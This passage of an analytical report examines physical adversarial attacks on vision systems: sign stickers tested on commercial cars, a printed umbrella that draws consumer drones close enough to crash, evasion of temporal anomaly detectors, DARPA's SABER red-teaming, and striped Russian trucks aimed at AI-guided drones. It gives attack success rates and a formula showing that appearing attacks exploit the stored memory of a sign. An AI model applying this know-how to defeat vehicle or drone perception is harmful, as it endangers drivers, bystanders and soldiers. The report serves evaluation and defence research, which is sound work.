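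Ten seconds is an arbitrary choice. The length of each run of missed frames in the Jeep footage might have provided an estimate of the real figure, but the report doesn't give those lengths.

Even if the errors are independent, one detection every 3.3 seconds may be of little use. A vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 45 metres in that time, so the tracker has to connect isolated sightings. This should be easy on an empty desert road, but it would be much harder in traffic or with a detector that produces false reports about as often as correct ones.

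The rule for combining frames matters as well. In the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.8% of frames. Suppose that the classifier was right in all the other frames and that errors were independent. A system that takes a majority vote over five frames is then wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.848^{k}\,0.152^{5-k}\approx 0.97$$

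Voting makes the attack more reliable here, because the attack already succeeds in most frames. But the chance that at least one of the five frames is classified correctly is 1 − 0.848⁵, or about 56%, so a car that brakes for any single "stop" label would stop more than half the time. Over 30 frames, the chance rises above 99%. Such a cautious rule also causes false alarms. If a detector reports a nonexistent object in 1% of frames, again independently, a system that reacts to every report will have at least one false alarm in 26% of all seconds.

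A badly designed rule can fail without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it had too little history to predict her path. A patch might defeat a tracker built like that by making it repeatedly change a vehicle's label, without hiding the vehicle.

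### Decoys and small drones

The RAND team studied only hiding attacks and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. The odds are better for decoys. If a pattern makes a false launcher appear in only 15% of frames, independently, a system that reacts to any one of five frames will report it 56% of the time, and every report uses up an analyst's time or possibly a missile. However, the defender can see the decoy and train the system on it. An inflatable dummy might also work, without the attacker needing to know anything about the model.

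RAND's objection about scale applies to surveillance from far away. A small attack drone, of the kind now common in Ukraine, flies towards its target, so the pattern grows in its camera until it is easy to resolve, but this may happen too late to help. If the 100-foot limit held for such a drone, one approaching at 60 miles per hour would be within range of the patch for only the last 1.1 seconds, when its tracker might already have locked on. A larger pattern would start working sooner. The Jeep trial did not include a drone attacking its target, so it provides little evidence on whether a patch would work against one.

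### Official red-teaming since 2025

The US military treats the question as open. DARPA, its advanced research agency, is running a programme called SABER to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown". SABER will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years.

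The plan covers much of what RAND left out. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and will have to consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will judge the team by how far it degrades both the system and the decisions of the person supervising it. The plan also covers ways of attacking an opponent's AI-enabled drones, although Lohn had suggested in 2020 that restraint might serve the United States better because it has the most to lose if AI proves vulnerable.

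DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, which is unsurprising given the schedule. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar period with drones. If the schedule began with the February contract, the drone exercises will end in late 2027.

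Even then, outsiders may learn little, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication. The red team may also combine printed patches with hacking and electronic warfare, so a successful attack would not necessarily show that the patch was responsible. In his interview with SIGNAL Media, the programme manager gave carrying supplies and evacuating casualties as examples of what the vehicles are for. A pattern that sends a supply truck off course would be a serious finding, but an attack on route-finding may not work on target recognition, which is a different task.

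## Tests of commercial products and observation of the war in Ukraine

Researchers can attack commercial cars and drones as complete systems without access to the software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a team from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University tried three published hiding attacks on four cars that read traffic signs for the driver. The team does not say which cars it tested, by agreement with the manufacturers, but it names five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

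### Sign attacks on four cars

The attacks were the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method called FTE. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt each attack. It designed one version against YOLOv5 and another against Faster R-CNN, using these models as substitutes for the cars' own and relying on the attacks to transfer. On a sunny rooftop car park, the team drove each car towards the altered sign from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The team ran each combination three times.

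The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two both involved the same car and a stop sign, which the attack hid in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

Those earlier figures also predicted individual results poorly. The stickers produced one of the two successes despite having the lowest reported transfer rate of the three attacks, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had also fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model in its inventors' tests, but it failed against all four cars here.

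Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a true success rate as high as 63%. The 84 failures together are more persuasive, though at 5 miles per hour the cameras had several times longer to detect the sign than they would on a normal road. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every model from five brands, one of which the team did not test.

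### Why one sighting can be enough

The team also found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, a behaviour the team calls spatial memorisation. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Those three cars reacted every time as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object about three seconds after the last detection.

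With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose both attacks always fail in the first half of the approach and always work in the second. Both have a 50% success rate per frame, but the hiding attack never succeeds overall because the car has stored the real sign by the time the attack starts working. The appearing attack always gets its false sign into the memory.

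To estimate success over a whole approach, the team divides the road into n stretches and measures the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works in each:

$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\qquad \text{appearing}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally starts to see the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the minimum time the detector must see a sign for the car to store it. The exponent is therefore the number of chances to store a sign in each stretch. If there are five chances in total and the attack works half the time, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds in 3% of approaches, while an attempt to make a false sign appear succeeds in 97%.

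The team applied the formula to white-box versions of the three attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors and research detectors.

| Hiding attack | Frames hidden, average over 0–30 m | Frames hidden, worst 5 m stretch | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

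The formula again treats successive moments as independent, but this assumption has little effect on the estimates for two of the attacks. If a sticker hides the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, the detector will almost certainly detect the sign in that range, however well the sticker works at 25 metres. The estimate for the attack by Zhao and colleagues depends more on the assumption.

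Memory can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Frame by frame, the hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues did better than their appearing attack. Over a whole approach, the formula gives estimated success rates of 45.1% for the hiding attack and 87.6% for the appearing attack. When the team transferred both attacks to other research models, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%. The team did not try appearing attacks on the cars, so the high figures for false signs remain predictions.

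The team suggests that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on the cars, but its own results give that idea little support. The one car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled had one. Poor transfer is a simpler explanation for most of the failures.

A targeting system with the same kind of memory could keep a parked launcher on its map after a single detection. The memory would help less against a truck, which can be a kilometre away a minute later. It would also keep a decoy on the map after one false detection.

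### An umbrella against camera drones

To make a drone follow a person, the user selects that person on a screen. The drone's tracker stores that part of the image as a template, looks for the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. The drone then flies to keep the box at its original size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves forward, because a person who looks smaller is normally farther away.

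*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) exploited this rule with a printed umbrella. The person being followed opens it towards the drone, and the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. If the tracker's box is half the proper height, the drone moves in to about half its original distance. To make the box keep shrinking as the drone approached, the team optimised some patterns over simulated views from shorter and shorter distances. Against two trackers that the team had full access to, these patterns reduced the distance to half a metre in every trial. In these trials, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size, instead of letting it fly.

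The team then bought three consumer drones and flew each one ten times, with no access to the software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, never crashed, but it came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres, where a projector could interfere with its cameras, in 30%. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%. The Mini may have avoided crashing partly because it started farther away, although Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack some of its checks on the tracker.

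Only one of the umbrella patterns fooled the commercial drones. The team had designed it against MixFormer, a publicly available tracker, without the simulated approach. It looks somewhat like a standing person, so the drones may simply have followed a picture of a person. In the team's digital tests, patterns of this simpler kind scored 33.9% on average, slightly below the 36.0% for a printed photograph of the target. The main results for the commercial drones include no flights with such a photograph or a plain umbrella, so they show that a printed umbrella can draw a commercial drone closer, but not that the pattern has to be optimised.

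Xie and colleagues also tested three defences that look for inconsistencies over time. PercepGuard, which checks whether the box behaves like a pedestrian, raised an alarm for 60.7% of the original attacks but 2.8% after the team redesigned the pattern to evade it. VOGUES also checks the target's pose, and its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. It also raised false alarms for an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time. VisionGuard, which monitors the drone's own movement, missed the attack at every setting in simulation. The redesigns required knowledge of the tracker, and the team did not try them on the commercial drones.

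Like the drones that Xie and colleagues tested, a weapon's seeker may use software to follow a target that a person has selected. But they deliberately set out to lure the drone closer, which would help an attack drone hit its target. Someone defending a truck needs the seeker to lose the truck or drift off it. Xie and colleagues also worked mainly within 20 metres, in daylight, with a target who knew that the drone was there. A weapon may also have a thermal camera.

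### Striped trucks and the drones that hunt them

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns over their dark paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KamAZ trucks in two designs, one with zebra-like stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both designs cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

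A Russian blogger quoted in a France 24 article, which Modern Ghana republished as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet. The Hornet is an American-made attack drone, reportedly priced at about $6,000, that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. Another blogger, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), wrote that it usually flies along roads at about 200 metres. RAND's printed patches stopped working well below that height, but stripes across a whole truck are much coarser and should stay visible from farther away.

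The stripes make a truck easier for people to spot, so they can help only when software is searching for it. Newdick presumes they are meant for the phase in which a drone searches for targets by itself.

A year earlier, there was little such searching to disrupt. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could stay locked on a target, but a person had to choose it, and the lock was unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

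By September 2026, according to a defence source cited by Janes (2026), Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the drone's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, likewise says that the Hornet can operate without a link to its operator.

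A drone's capabilities do not show how its crews use it. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology platform, told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that strikes are "always authorized by a human". The broadcaster's report also describes an attack sequence in which the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it unaided. In July, the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, said that remote operators still flew battlefield drones. These accounts are compatible if the software searches for targets and steers the final dive, with a person approving the target in between. It is not publicly known whether any Hornet has attacked without that approval.

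In that arrangement, the paint is most likely to work before the operator selects a target. If the software does not flag a truck, an operator supervising several drones may never look at it. Once the operator has selected the truck, the stripes probably matter much less. A template-based tracker, like those in the umbrella tests, would store the truck's image with the stripes included, and their strong contrast might even make the truck easier to follow.

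### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

The stripes fit the broad definition of an adversarial example, since someone apparently painted them to make a model fail, but nothing suggests that anyone optimised them against a particular model. This would be easiest with the Hornet's own software. Russian forces have captured and dismantled a Hornet, but according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, they did not get the software that makes it work.

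A striped truck is better described as an out-of-distribution input, unlike the images on which the model was trained. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the Texas laboratory, gave RFE/RL this explanation of the paint. An optimised pattern changes the model's scores in a direction the attacker has calculated, whereas nobody knows beforehand in which direction or how far unfamiliar paint will change them. The model may miss the truck or still recognise it from the cab, the outline or the shadow. High success rates for optimised patterns in the laboratory therefore don't show how well the stripes work.

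Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector. Developers cannot simply make the detector more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles, because one trained on military buses should not start reporting school buses.

Others doubt that the paint will achieve much. One of the Russian bloggers quoted by France 24 thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Several analysts pointed to thermal cameras, which respond to heat from the engine rather than to visible patterns. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, said that much depends on how a drone combines its thermal and visible-light cameras and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat. Stripes alone will not hide a warm truck if the software accepts a target that either camera detects.

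Humphreys thinks the paint may work better than many people realise, but not for long. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. RAND's radar test supports his view that retraining would counter the paint, since retraining restored almost all of the lost performance in that test. Developers may not need thousands of real photographs, because they can put random stripes on simulated trucks. A model trained on enough of these might also cope with the next design, which would break the cycle, but Newdick notes that it is unclear how hard this would be.

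Retraining could also make the painted lorries easier to find. Hardly anything else on a road looks like a zebra-striped lorry, so developers could train the drones to look for the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag similar-looking things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

Russia had tried something similar on its bombers. From about August 2023, satellite images showed aircraft with old tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. But Moore was talking about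 models in general and gave no figures. Her remark makes the idea plausible but does not show that any missile missed a bomber because of tyres.

### What nobody has measured in public

As of early December 2026, no measurement of the stripes' effect appears to be public. Copeland and Brown, in *Ukraine uses AI-guided drones to disrupt Russian supply lines*, cite an analyst who had confirmed the destruction of 150 vehicles more than 20 kilometres behind the front, but the figure does not separate striped vehicles from others. No one has published a test of a detector on the striped trucks. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics, so it is not known whether anyone has retrained the Hornet's software.

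Video from the front cannot show whether striped paint hides trucks from the software, because Ukrainian units publish footage of trucks they hit, and a truck that the software overlooks leaves nothing to publish. A count of wrecks would also mislead unless it included how many painted and unpainted trucks had used the same roads. Crews may well paint the trucks that face the greatest danger, so painted trucks could suffer heavier losses even if the paint works.

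Anyone with photographs of the same type of truck with and without the stripes could run public detectors on them to test whether the stripes disrupt ordinary models, but this would not show whether they disrupt the Hornet's. So far, attack success rates on complete systems have been published only for civilian cars and camera drones, and the painted trucks are evidence of what Russian crews hope will work.
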